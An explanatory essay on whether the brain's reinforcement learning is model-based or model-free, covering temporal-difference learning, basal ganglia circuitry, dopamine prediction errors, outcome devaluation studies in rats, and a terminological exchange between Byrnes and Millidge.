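# Is the brain's reinforcement learning model-based or model-free? The basal ganglia, the cortex and human values

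## What are model-free and model-based learning, and which parts of the brain are involved?

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward and punishment which situations to seek and which actions to take. It can be model-free or model-based. A model-free learner keeps a running estimate of how well things have turned out after each situation or action, and doesn't predict what an action will lead to. A model-based learner has a world model, which is learned knowledge of how situations follow from one another and from actions. It uses this model to predict the outcomes of its actions, then chooses based on how much it values those outcomes now.

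People seem to use both model-based and model-free learning. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv) gives the example of someone who has just moved house. She can plan a new route home from work, but if she is chatting to a friend on the way, she may well turn towards her old address. Researchers disagree about how the brain does this. On the division-of-labour view, the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex that help select actions, learn without a model, while the cortex (the brain's folded outer sheet) holds the world model and does the planning. On the whole-system view, the cortex, the basal ganglia and the structures that work with them form a single model-based learner. Part of the disagreement is about what "model-based" should mean, but researchers agree on the mathematics of the two methods and on most of the anatomy.

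### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning theory describes behaviour as a series of steps. At each step the learner is in some state, which consists of whatever in its situation matters for what to do next. For example, a rat at a lever is in a different state from the same rat at a food hopper. The learner takes an action, such as pressing the lever or walking away. The action leads to a new state, sometimes only with a certain probability, and brings a reward. The reward is a single number, positive for something good, negative for something bad, and zero most of the time.

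The value of a state is the total reward the learner can expect from there onwards. Standing next to a lever can have a high value if food reliably follows, even though the lever itself isn't food. Later rewards usually count for less, depending on a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. If the coming rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃, …, the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, so with γ = 0.9, a pellet worth 1 that arrives at the third step adds 0.81. A learner with γ = 0 counts only the next reward. Setting γ = 1 means no discounting, which works as long as the task ends.

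### Learning without a model

A learner could wait for each episode to finish, add up the rewards and average the totals over many episodes. Temporal-difference learning is quicker off the mark, because it corrects each estimate using the next one. Suppose the learner goes from state s to state s′ and receives reward r on the way. Its estimate before the step was V(s). After the step it has a better one, r + γV(s′), in which the first part is an actual reward and the second is a fresher guess about the rest. The gap between the two is the temporal-difference error, written δ (delta):

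δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is a reward prediction error: the difference between the reward received or newly expected and the reward that was expected before. A positive δ means that things have turned out better than the old estimate implied. The learner then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate, α (alpha), sets how far the estimate moves at each update. With α = 0.5, the estimate moves halfway to its target each time. Neither equation includes a prediction of which state will follow another. The learner looks up V(s′) only after it reaches s′. It ends up with a cached value, a stored estimate of future reward that does not record which outcome produced it.

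An animal that knows how good a state is must still choose what to do in it. One common design therefore combines a critic, which estimates the state's value, V(s), with an actor, which selects actions. The same δ trains both. The critic uses it to correct V(s), while the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action it just took if δ is positive and less likely if δ is negative. An action can therefore be strengthened even when it brings no immediate reward, as long as it leads to a state with a higher value.

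Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, use a version of the actor-critic method in which the actor stores an "advantage" for each action, which is the long-run value of taking that action minus the long-run value of the state. Other model-free methods have no separate actor and instead store a value for every action in every state, then pick the action with the highest value in the current state.

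### Choosing with a model

A model-based learner works the value out when it needs it. Its world model supplies P(s′|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and r(s′), the reward on reaching s′. The value of the action is then

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a)[r(s′) + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

This equation is easiest to read from the inside outwards. For each state s′ that might come next, it adds the reward there to the discounted value of the best action a′ available from that state (the "max"). It then weights each result by the probability of reaching s′ and adds them up (the Σ). Since Q appears on both sides, each step of the calculation requires the same calculation one step further on. The calculation therefore branches into a tree of possible futures, which ends where nothing further happens. A rollout follows one path through that tree, step by step.

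The learner must also acquire the model from experience, but much of that experience need not involve reward. A rat can learn how a maze's corridors connect just by wandering through it. Daw and colleagues split the model into three parts: the transitions between states, the outcomes in each state (such as a food pellet or a drink), and how much the animal currently values each outcome. The third part can change by itself. For example, a meal makes a pellet less attractive without changing how the levers or food hoppers work.

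### A lever, a hopper and a pellet

Suppose a rat presses a lever, reaches a food hopper and eats a pellet worth 1. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 1, and let the values of the lever and the hopper start at zero. Each trial has two updates. The first is to the lever's value, when the rat reaches the hopper but has not yet had a reward. The second is to the hopper's value, when the rat eats the pellet and the trial ends.

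| Trial | δ on reaching the hopper | Lever value afterwards | δ on eating the pellet | Hopper value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

On the first trial, the lever's value stays at zero because the hopper's value is still zero when the rat gets there. On the second trial, the hopper's value is 0.5, so arriving there produces a positive error and the lever's value begins to rise. The error at the pellet shrinks as the pellet becomes less surprising. With more trials, both values approach 1. Value spreads back from the food by one state per trial, so in a chain of ten states, the first would still have a value of zero after nine trials.

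A model-based rat could learn the value of pressing much sooner. It can learn from one trial that pressing leads to the hopper and that the hopper holds a pellet. If it assumes that this will happen every time, the equation immediately gives pressing a value of 1.

Now suppose that after the third trial an experimenter makes the pellet worthless, well away from the lever, perhaps by letting the rat eat some pellets and then giving it a drug that makes it ill. In the rat's world model, only the reward for eating a pellet changes, from 1 to 0. The next time the rat works out the value of pressing the lever, the tree still runs from lever to hopper to pellet, but the pellet is worth 0, so pressing is too. The cached value of the lever is still 0.5, because the rat has not returned to the lever or the hopper and so has had no prediction errors that could correct either value. Psychologists call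 this outcome devaluation, and it became the standard way to tell the two kinds of control apart in animals.

The lever's cached value is slow to correct even when the rat goes back, presses the lever, reaches the hopper and eats a pellet that is now worth 0. On the first such trial, the lever's value rises from 0.5 to about 0.69, because the hopper's value is still 0.875 when the rat arrives. Eating the pellet then lowers the hopper's value, so the lever's value falls to 0.56 on the next trial and 0.39 on the one after.

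As Drummond and Niv explain, the learner cannot subtract the pellet's value from its stored total. A cached value is a sum of expected future rewards, and the learner has kept only the sum. If pressing had sometimes led to pellets and sometimes to water, the 0.5 would combine the two, and the learner could not tell how much of it came from pellets.

### What each method costs

Model-free choice takes little computation, since the learner only has to retrieve a few stored values and compare them. But the learner needs many trials before those values are accurate, and more whenever the world or the animal's needs change. The model-based method makes far better use of each observation. Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, give the example of a blocked road. A planner changes that one part of its map, and every route that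 used the road changes in value as a result.

Planning takes a lot of computation. With three actions to choose from at every step, looking ten steps ahead means comparing 59,049 sequences, even before allowing for uncertainty about where each action leads. The search takes time and occupies working memory. The planner can shorten it by ignoring unpromising branches, but it can then miss a sequence that starts badly and ends well, such as a queen sacrifice that leads to checkmate. Small errors in the model also compound with every further step. A planner with limited time and an imperfect model can therefore do worse than a well-practised habit, so I think Drummond and Niv are right to treat neither method as the irrational one.

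Model-based and model-free methods also combine well. A chess player in the middle of a game looks a few moves ahead and then judges the resulting position by its general appearance, which amounts to a short model-based search that uses cached values to evaluate the positions it reaches. Daw and colleagues therefore place purely model-based and purely model-free learning at two ends of a spectrum. This makes the two methods harder to locate in the brain, because a region that stores cached values might be used for planning.

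### The circuit

The main circuit runs from the cortex to the striatum, through the output nuclei of the basal ganglia to the thalamus, and back to the cortex. The striatum is the main input structure of the basal ganglia. Almost the entire cortex, including the areas for movement, sensation and emotion, sends excitatory connections to it. *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape* lists further inputs from the thalamus, the amygdala and the hippocampus.

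Striatal neurons inhibit the cells they contact. Some project directly to the output nuclei, the substantia nigra pars reticulata and the internal segment of the globus pallidus. Neurons in these nuclei fire steadily even when the animal is at rest, so they normally inhibit the thalamus. When the cortex excites the striatal neurons, they inhibit the output neurons. This releases the thalamus from inhibition, and it excites the cortex. *Embodied sensorimotor control* describes the same sequence.

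Anatomists call this route the direct pathway. An indirect pathway passes through the external segment of the globus pallidus and has the opposite effect, increasing the output neurons' inhibition of their targets. In a third route, the hyperdirect pathway, the cortex bypasses the striatum and excites the subthalamic nucleus, which excites the output neurons. *Motor cortex directly excites the substantia nigra pars reticulata* reports a direct connection from the motor cortex to one of the output nuclei. The four-stage loop is therefore a useful simplification.

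The circuit through the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus forms a closed loop. Foster, Barry and colleagues (2021), in *The mouse cortico–basal ganglia–thalamic network*, injected pairs of tracers into the striatum and the thalamus of mice. One tracer in each pair travelled forwards along the axons and the other travelled backwards. The tracers met in a patch of the substantia nigra and a patch of motor cortex, where the team had not injected them, as expected if all four regions form one loop. Across the whole network, the team found six such parallel loops, each returning to the cortical neurons that feed it.

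Counts of the loops vary, and *What can clinical disorders involving the basal ganglia tell us* describes five in three groups: motor, associative (roughly, thinking and planning) and limbic (emotion and motivation). The loops are not fully separate inside the basal ganglia. When Foster and colleagues divided the nuclei into small boxes, each box in the substantia nigra received input from about 6.5 striatal territories on average, compared with 3.75 in the external globus pallidus.

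Drummond and Niv associate model-free learning with a loop through the dorsolateral (upper outer) striatum, and model-based control with a parallel loop through the prelimbic cortex and the dorsomedial (upper inner) striatum. Both loops run through the basal ganglia, so even on a fairly standard version of the division-of-labour view, planning involves the basal ganglia as well as the cortex.

Several structures outside the ring influence it or are controlled by it. The midbrain dopamine neurons lie in the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra pars compacta. They send dopamine to the striatum, where it changes the strength of connections from the cortex. The neurons' brief bursts and pauses in firing resemble δ. Daw and colleagues place the critic in the ventral (lower) striatum, which receives dopamine mainly from the ventral tegmental area, and the actor in the dorsal (upper)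 striatum, which receives it mainly from the substantia nigra pars compacta. Dopamine neurons in the two midbrain areas respond in much the same way, as expected if a single error trains both the critic and the actor.

The hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, is best known for forming and retrieving memories of particular events. In *Hippocampal function and reinforcement learning*, Daou and Lee (2025) describe how it also influences reward-guided decisions. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors bodily needs such as hunger, thirst and salt balance, so it helps determine how much a food pellet is worth to the animal at the time.

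The brainstem contains motor centres that produce movements such as turning, orienting and fleeing. The output nuclei of the basal ganglia project to these centres as well as to the thalamus, and steadily inhibit both. *The Basal Ganglia Downstream Control of Action* (Frost-Nylén, Thompson and colleagues, 2023) reports this basic arrangement throughout the vertebrates. The arrangement lets the basal ganglia release a movement without going back through the cortex.

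## What do the two sides disagree about?

The division-of-labour view comes in two versions. The older one, the standard account in neuroscience since 2005, describes two controllers that compete to direct an animal's behaviour. Beren Millidge, a researcher in machine learning and neuroscience, set out a newer version in a 2023 essay. In his version, the prefrontal cortex (the front part of the cortex) learns how to plan. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, holds the whole-system view. He and Millidge compared their positions in the comments on the essay, and much of their disagreement turned out to be about the term "model-based".

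### Two controllers that compete

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposed that the brain runs a model-free and a model-based learner side by side. The dorsolateral striatum caches values, while the prefrontal cortex searches a world model. Both estimate the value of every available action, and the brain uses the more certain estimate for each one. Uncertainty here means ignorance of an action's value, not chance in its outcome. A rat that knows a lever delivers a reward half the time is certain of the lever's value, even though it can't predict the result of each press.

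In Daw and colleagues' simulations, each controller keeps a range of possible values for an action, and the controller with the narrower range decides what the rat does. At first the planner is more certain because it makes better use of each observation, while the cached values improve slowly. But no planner can search every path, so they assume that each step of the search adds some error. Pressing a lever is two steps from the food, and after enough training its cached value becomes the more certain estimate. Entering the food hopper is only one step away, and the planner's estimate for it stays more certain however long the training goes on. The planner's estimate for the lever also stays more certain when the rat has two actions that earn two different foods, because the rat then has less experience of each.

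On this account, an animal acts out of habit when its cached value is the better guide. Daw and colleagues contrast this with an idea from economics, in which impulsive or emotional processes interfere with a rational planner. Both of their controllers are meant to maximize reward.

The 2005 paper uses "prefrontal" as a conventional label for a circuit that probably includes the dorsomedial striatum, and suggests that the competition may really be between the dorsomedial and dorsolateral loops. Later summaries often shorten this to "the cortex plans and the basal ganglia form habits". In a book chapter from the same year, Daw and colleagues call the evidence for the prefrontal half of the account "rather more flimsy" than the evidence for the basal ganglia, and say the tasks were too simple to show whether animals really search a model. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures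 for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* assigns model-free control to the dorsolateral striatum, model-based control to the dorsomedial striatum, and a role in building the model to the ventral striatum.

Researchers also disagree about how the two controllers combine. Lei and Solway (2022) write in *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* that most earlier work assumed the controllers run independently and their influences add up. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes another possibility, in which the model-based system trains the model-free one by giving it examples, and so could influence behavior without controlling it directly.

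### Planning as a learned skill

Millidge agrees that the basal ganglia learn without a model, probably with something like an actor and a critic. In his account, most of the cortex builds a world model by learning to predict sensory input. The prefrontal cortex also learns from reward, and it partly learns how to think, such as how to work through a plan one step at a time. He thinks planning is slow and takes effort because evolution did not supply a ready-made search procedure.

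This idea is called meta-reinforcement learning, meaning that one learning process produces another. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, demonstrated it with an artificial neural network whose activity feeds back into itself, which lets it keep track of recent events. They used model-free reinforcement learning to train the network on a long series of problems. In each problem, the network repeatedly chose between left and right. The two choices were rewarded with different probabilities, which changed from one problem to the next.

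The team then froze the network's connections and gave it new problems. The network still tried both options and settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms for such problems. Since its connections were frozen, the new learning must have taken place in its activity. When the team trained it on a task designed to detect planning, the network made the choices that researchers usually take as a sign of model-based control, even though its training had been model-free.

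Wang and colleagues' result shows that model-free training can produce behaviour that looks model-based, but not that the cortex can do this by itself. Their network represents the prefrontal cortex and the connected parts of the basal ganglia and thalamus as a single set of units, so the result is equally consistent with the whole loop learning to plan.

### One learner with several parts

Byrnes thinks the cortex, striatum and brainstem do different jobs within one system. Roughly, the cortex comes up with a thought (such as a plan and its expected result), the striatum estimates how good it is, and the hypothalamus and brainstem accept or overrule that estimate. If the thought is good enough, the animal acts on it.

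This account explains habits without a second controller. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes gives the example of walking to a shelf to get some candy. At first he goes only because he is thinking of the candy. After many repetitions, the walk itself has taken on some of the candy's value, and he may set off without thinking of the candy. He would then go even if the candy had lost its appeal, because he is no longer thinking of it.

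Byrnes's system updates its values by temporal-difference learning, so it has cached values too. Daw and colleagues think control passes from one system to another, whereas Byrnes thinks there is a single system that sometimes thinks about the outcome and sometimes doesn't. He suspects that "model-based versus model-free" is a natural way for AI researchers to classify algorithms but may not help much in understanding the brain.

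### The exchange between Byrnes and Millidge

Byrnes began by suggesting that he and Millidge might not disagree. He describes the whole brain as a model-based learner, and Millidge had described only the basal ganglia as model-free. Both could be right if the cortex is the model. (He added that they did disagree about some details of the basal ganglia, but thought that these mattered little here.)

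Millidge replied that there was some disagreement, at least about the term "model-based". He uses it only when the system that selects actions itself uses a model to plan, with explicit rollouts. Having a model somewhere else in the brain isn't enough. He doesn't think the basal ganglia plan this way, but he thinks the prefrontal cortex has learned to, so he calls the basal ganglia model-free and the cortex model-based.

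Byrnes concluded that this was just a difference in terminology, and that he used "model-based" more broadly. He granted that most computer science papers on model-based reinforcement learning use step-by-step rollouts, but he thought this was because researchers had settled on one way of building such systems, and that the term doesn't require it. He also said rollouts are not built into the brain, though people may learn to do them as a strategy. Millidge had already said much the same about the prefrontal cortex.

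Another commenter pointed out that a critic can rely on a model to varying degrees, even when the actor doesn't use one. Millidge agreed, and said that the actor and critic can learn by model-free methods while the states they learn about come from the world model. He called this the key point of his essay, because it would explain how people can come to want something as abstract as justice.

### Three meanings of "model-based"

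"Model-based" has three meanings in the exchange. The weakest is that the system has a model somewhere. A stronger one is that it learns values for the model's states, so the things it values are situations or ideas that the model supplies. The strongest is that it chooses actions by rollouts, simulating step by step what each one would lead to.

An experiment that Wang and colleagues describe illustrates the middle meaning, which is the least familiar. On each trial, a monkey had to look at a target that appeared on the left or the right. Only one side earned juice at a time, and the rewarded side switched occasionally. As soon as the monkey had experienced the change on one side, its dopamine neurons responded differently to the target on the other side, even though the monkey had not yet seen the new outcome there.

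Suppose the monkey's cortex tracks whether the current state is "left pays" or "right pays". This state is latent, which means the cortex has to infer it because the monkey can't see it directly. Over many swaps, the monkey has learned that the right-hand target is worth 1 when right pays and 0 when left pays. When the left-hand target unexpectedly brings no juice, the cortex switches to "right pays", and the right-hand target's stored value of 1 applies immediately. This is still ordinary temporal-difference learning, except that the cortex supplies the states.

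The monkey used the model to work out which state it was in, and then only had to look up a value. A learner that distinguished only between "left target" and "right target" would have kept treating the right target as worthless until it tried that target again.

Some methods fall between these meanings. One is the successor representation, which Daw and colleagues mention in their chapter. It stores the outcomes that usually follow from each state, but not their worth, which is filled in later. For the rat in the earlier example, the entry for the lever would be "one pellet". If the pellet's worth falls from 1 to 0, so does the lever's, so a rat using this method can pass the outcome devaluation test without doing any rollouts. But if an experimenter moves the walls of a maze, the stored outcomes are wrong until the animal relearns them.

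Another such method, DYNA, uses a model to generate simulated experience and trains cached values on that experience. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) places both methods between the model-free and model-based extremes. Byrnes's account is also hard to classify, because in it a thought can include an action and its expected result without the steps in between.

The table shows which parts of the brain fit each meaning on the three accounts.

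| Account | Has a model | Learns values over the model's states | Chooses by rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two controllers | The prefrontal circuit, probably including the dorsomedial striatum | Left open | The prefrontal circuit does; the dorsolateral striatum doesn't |
| Millidge | The cortex | The basal ganglia and the prefrontal cortex | The prefrontal cortex does, as a learned skill; the basal ganglia don't |
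| Byrnes | The cortex | The striatum | The cortex sometimes does, as a learned strategy; the basal ganglia don't |

The middle entry for the two-controller account is "left open" because Daw and colleagues' simulations give both controllers the same ready-made list of states, such as "food delivered". A real brain has to work out the states itself. If the cortex does this for the dorsolateral striatum too, even the habit system learns values for states that come from a model.

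In all three accounts, the whole brain is model-based in the weakest sense, but it doesn't always choose by rollouts. Millidge and Byrnes agree on nearly everything in the table, so Byrnes was right that this part of their disagreement was about words. But Millidge's definition is too narrow. His essay suggests that people mostly plan by querying their world model for a course of action that fits a goal, and only occasionally by simulating each step, so most human planning would not be model-based by his definition. Byrnes's definition is too broad, since it also covers a brain with two separate controllers, which he rejects.

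Neuroscientists usually define "model-based" by how the brain works out values. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* describes model-based learning as looking ahead by combining information about reward with knowledge of how one state leads to another. This is closer to Millidge's usage than to Byrnes's, but it doesn't require the brain to look ahead one step at a time.

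### How much does Byrnes's basic argument prove?

Byrnes thinks it should be uncontroversial that the brain is a model-based reinforcement learner, and he argues from everyday experience. A child expects to be able to buy a ball at the toy shop, so she has a model. If she sees that a ball doesn't bounce, she changes her expectations, and if she wants a bouncy ball she buys a different one, so she uses the model to make choices. If she drops a ball on her foot and it hurts, she probably won't do it again, so she also learns from reward and punishment. Byrnes says this is all he means by the phrase, and he doesn't think the brain works exactly like any published algorithm.

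Each of these observations is hard to deny, and together they rule out a purely model-free brain, but neither Millidge nor Daw and colleagues think the brain is purely model-free. Every step of the argument would also be true of a brain with two controllers instead of a single learner. In such a brain, the prefrontal circuit could supply the model and use it to choose the ball, while pain trained the cached values in the striatum.

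To get to the whole-system view, Byrnes needs to show that the model and the learning from reward belong to the same process. Another of his examples, a child who has burnt himself on a hot stove, comes closer to showing this. The child comes to think of touching the stove as bad, and uses what he knows about the world to avoid it, so the pain has changed the value of something in his model. But the model-based controller in the two-controller account can do this too, because it also learns how good or bad each outcome is. The two accounts differ on whether the brain has a second system that can drive behaviour from its own cached values. Everyday examples can't settle this. When someone who has moved house turns towards her old address, a separate habit system may have taken over, or she may just not be thinking about where the turn leads.

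### What is left for experiments to settle

One factual question is what information the striatum receives from the cortex. Anatomy alone can't settle this, since almost the whole cortex projects to the striatum. If the dorsolateral striatum receives only the information that a lever is in view, a change in the value of the food can't affect its estimate of the value of pressing the lever until the rat has tried the lever again. If it also receives the cortex's prediction of which food will follow, its estimate can change at once. The answer may differ between parts of the striatum, as its three-way division would suggest.

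A related question is what dopamine teaches. In the standard account it trains cached values, and the 2005 paper calls its role in planning "wholly unresolved". Daw and colleagues' chapter predicts that if the dopamine response to a cue comes from a cached value, it should stay the same when the animal stops wanting the food. Wunderlich, Smittenaar and Dolan (2012), in *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior*, found that raising people's dopamine levels made their choices more model-based. That would be surprising if dopamine served only the habit system. But the result doesn't settle what dopamine teaches, because a higher dopamine level might help people plan without teaching them anything, for instance by improving their working memory.

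It is also unclear whether planning is innate or learned. Millidge and Byrnes both think people learn to do rollouts, but they differ slightly over what to call this. Byrnes sees no need for the term "meta-reinforcement learning", because learning that flashcards are useful seems to him like learning any other good, fairly abstract action. Millidge replied that the difference is small. The two-controller account assumes a planner without explaining where it comes from.

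As a test, Wang and colleagues suggest disrupting the bursts and pauses of dopamine during an animal's early training. If dopamine trains the prefrontal network to plan, this should keep model-based control from developing. An innate planner would need only to learn how the task works. But if dopamine also helps to teach the world model, the disruption would harm an innate planner too, and the test would be much less clear.

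The last disagreement is about how changing needs alter behaviour. A rat that is no longer hungry sometimes keeps pressing a lever for food until it has tasted the food while full. The usual explanation is that the planner has to learn from the taste that the food is now worth less. Daw and colleagues think the planner already gives the food a lower value, but that this estimate is uncertain, so the habit system controls behaviour until a taste removes the uncertainty. They predict that a rat with a disabled habit system would stop pressing without tasting the food first, whereas the usual explanation predicts no such effect.

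Byrnes proposes two ways that bodily state could affect behaviour. The striatum can learn from experience what a food is worth in a given state, or the hypothalamus and brainstem can respond differently to the same expectation of food. He thinks the second mechanism works mainly when the food is close, which would explain why rats that are full may keep pressing the lever but not open the food hopper. Daw and colleagues explain the same behaviour by the number of steps to the food, since their planner is most reliable when the food is one step away.

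## Why is model-free learning assigned to the basal ganglia, and how well has the case held up?

The case for model-free learning in the basal ganglia rests on two findings. Recordings from dopamine neurons suggested that the striatum receives a reward prediction error, and lesion experiments in rats then linked one part of the striatum to habits. Both findings have held up, but connecting them requires assuming that a habit is a cached value trained by dopamine, and this assumption is the weak point of the case.

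### Dopamine neurons and the prediction error

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys with the temporal-difference equation. In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever when a light came on, and then received a drop of juice. Early in training, most of its dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the burst came at the light instead, and the juice no longer produced one. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

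The equation δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) gives the same pattern. Let the juice be worth 1 and γ = 1. The value just before the light is roughly 0, because the monkey can't tell when the light will come.

| Event | r | V(s′) | V(s) | δ | Dopamine neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Light after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Burst |
| Juice after training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
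| Juice fails to arrive | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Dip |

Neurons that simply responded to reward would have kept firing at the juice. The burst returned when the juice was fully expected but came half a second early or late.

The same equation explains blocking, a result from animal learning. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then plays a sound along with the light, and the same food follows. The rat learns almost nothing about the sound, because the light already predicts the food and δ is therefore zero when the food arrives.

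Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded to rewards in this way, and they responded alike to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. The signal therefore seemed to be a single number that said how much better or worse things were than expected, without identifying the reward. A cached value needs no more than that. Schultz and colleagues saw the drawback: an animal that learned only from such a number might approach food when it was thirsty. They suggested that other structures keep track of which reward is which. (Later experiments found dopamine responses that value alone can't explain.)

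To time the dip correctly, their model also needed a separate input for each time step since the light came on, and they admitted that almost nothing was known about how the brain might supply these inputs. So even this textbook model-free learner depends on some other process to identify its current state.

### How dopamine could train the striatum

A prediction error can teach only if it changes connections. In the striatum, dopamine axons and cortical axons form synapses on the same tiny spines, which made the striatum an obvious place to look. Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning*, express the later evidence as a rule with three factors:

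Δw = f(δ) · x · y

Here w is the strength of a connection from a cortical neuron to a striatal one, x and y are the activities of the two neurons, and δ is the rise or fall in dopamine. A connection changes only if both neurons were active. Extra dopamine strengthens connections to direct-pathway cells, which promote actions, while a drop in dopamine strengthens connections to indirect-pathway cells, which suppress them.

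Lindsey and colleagues found that the usual account of how the direct and indirect pathways learn from success and failure doesn't work. Suppose a rat can go left or right, goes left, and gets a shock. On this account, the active cells are the direct-pathway cells that promote going left and the indirect-pathway cells that suppress going right. Dopamine falls, which strengthens the cortical input to the indirect-pathway cells. Next time they suppress going right even more, so the rat is more likely to go left again. In simulations, a striatum built this way learned a two-choice task when correct choices brought reward, but not when wrong choices brought punishment.

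The proposed solution is a second signal to the striatum, which arrives once the animal has chosen an action and excites both the cells that promote that action and the cells that suppress it. If D is the activity of the first group and I is the activity of the second, the tendency to act depends on D − I. In a simple linear version of the rule, dopamine changes D in proportion to δD and I in proportion to −δI, where δ is the prediction error, so D − I changes in proportion to δ(D + I). Exciting both groups equally therefore leaves the current choice unchanged but directs learning to the chosen action. Recordings from freely moving mice support this, since cells of both kinds that regulate the same behaviour were active together. The striatum can therefore learn from a prediction error as the theory requires, though it needs a signal of which action the animal took.

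In 1999 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed classifying brain structures by how they learn. In his scheme, the cerebellum learns from detailed error signals, the basal ganglia learn from reward, and the cortex learns without supervision, by picking up regularities in its input. This fits the division-of-labour view well, because unsupervised learning is a natural way to acquire a world model. But a system can learn from reward and still use a model to choose, so showing that the basal ganglia do reinforcement learning does not show that they do it model-free. The evidence that their learning is model-free came from behaviour.

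### Rats that no longer want the food

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the outcome devaluation test with rats in the early 1980s. In the standard version, which Daw and colleagues review, the rat gets no food after it returns to the lever. If it did, ordinary prediction errors would lower the cached values, and a purely model-free rat would press the lever more slowly too.

After moderate training, rats press a lever less when the food it delivers has been devalued, so they must be using some knowledge of what the lever produces. Adams reported in 1982 that after long training they carry on pressing. But long training doesn't always have this effect. Rats that have learned two actions for two different foods stay sensitive to devaluation.

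Lesion studies then showed that the two kinds of behaviour depend on different parts of the striatum. In *From habits to actions*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2002) trained rats on interval schedules, where a press earns a reward only after some time has passed. Pressing faster earns few extra rewards, and rats trained this way form habits easily. Rats with an intact striatum pressed at similar rates whether or not the researchers had made the reward aversive.

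Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, used the same kind of schedule with sucrose as the reward. Rats with a damaged dorsolateral striatum learned the task fairly normally but pressed less once the sucrose lost its appeal. The damage came before training, so it kept a habit from forming. Depriving this area of dopamine has a similar effect.

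Damage to the dorsomedial striatum has the opposite effect. Rats with this damage keep pressing for a devalued food even after only moderate training, when healthy rats would cut back. Damage to the prefrontal cortex can have either effect, depending on which part is damaged.

| Area damaged or silenced | Belongs to | Response to devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsolateral striatum | Basal ganglia | Rats press less, even after long training |
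| Infralimbic cortex | Prefrontal cortex | Rats press less, even after long training |
| Dorsomedial striatum | Basal ganglia | Rats keep pressing, even after moderate training |
| Prelimbic cortex | Prefrontal cortex | Rats keep pressing, even after moderate training |

The striatum and the prefrontal cortex thus each have parts that support habits and parts that support goal-directed action. (The infralimbic result could also mean that this area helps select which controller is in charge.) Rats need the dorsomedial striatum, part of the basal ganglia, for goal-directed action from the start of training, before any habit has formed. A lesion can't show what this region contributes. It might estimate how good a predicted outcome is, connect actions with their outcomes, or just pass on a plan that the cortex has made.

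The test also can't distinguish a rat that keeps pressing out of strong habit from one whose planning has failed for some other reason. *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* (Garrett, Allan and Daw, 2023) raises this problem for research on addiction, where compulsive behaviour is often blamed on an overactive model-free system.

The two controllers may also work together. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) proposes that one kind of memory runs practised sequences of movements, while another evaluates whether they are worth performing. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (2013) reports evidence for such a hierarchy. A rat that had chosen "press, then go to the hopper" as a single unit might finish it without reconsidering halfway, and so appear to act out of habit even though it had chosen the sequence to get the food.

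### Why would practice turn a plan into a habit?

In Daw and colleagues' theory, the brain uses whichever controller's estimate of an action's value is less uncertain, even if the other controller's estimate is higher. For practice to shift control from one to the other, it must therefore change which estimate is less uncertain.

Both controllers' estimates become more certain with practice, but never fully certain, because the controllers gradually discount old observations to allow for possible changes in the world. This discounting reduces the cache's certainty more, because information about a reward travels back through it one step at a time and is partly out of date when it arrives.

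Daw and colleagues' model shifts to habit only because it assumes that each step of the planner's search adds some error. Without that error, the planner would remain more reliable than the habit system however long training lasted. They chose the error to represent the difficulty of searching a large decision tree and did not measure it in an animal.

The assumption is reasonable, and it explains a lot for such a small assumption. But the evidence is weak for one of the findings it explains, that well-trained rats enter the hopper less often for a devalued food. In the experiment that Daw and colleagues cite, the effect was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled several groups of rats. The theory also predicts that unexpected changes in a task favour planning and that extra mental demands favour habit. It assumes that a habit is a cached value, so it doesn't test what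 a habit is.

### Habits without values

Insensitivity to devaluation shows only that the lever press doesn't depend on the food's current value. A cached value would produce this insensitivity, but so would a direct link from seeing the lever to pressing it. *Habits without Values*, by Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, models such links. In the model, taking an action in a situation makes the animal more likely to take it there again, whether or not a reward follows.

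Let H(s,a) be the strength of the habit of taking action a in state s. In a simple form of the rule, the habit for the action just taken changes by

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[1 − H(s,a)]

while the habits for other actions in the same state weaken towards 0. With α = 0.5, three repetitions bring the strength from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. A cached value follows exactly the same path if each repetition earns a pellet worth 1. Now make the pellet worthless and let the rat eat it once more. The cached value drops to about 0.44, while the habit rises to about 0.94. As long as an action keeps paying off, the two kinds of learning look the same, and they separate only when the animal repeats something that doesn't pay.

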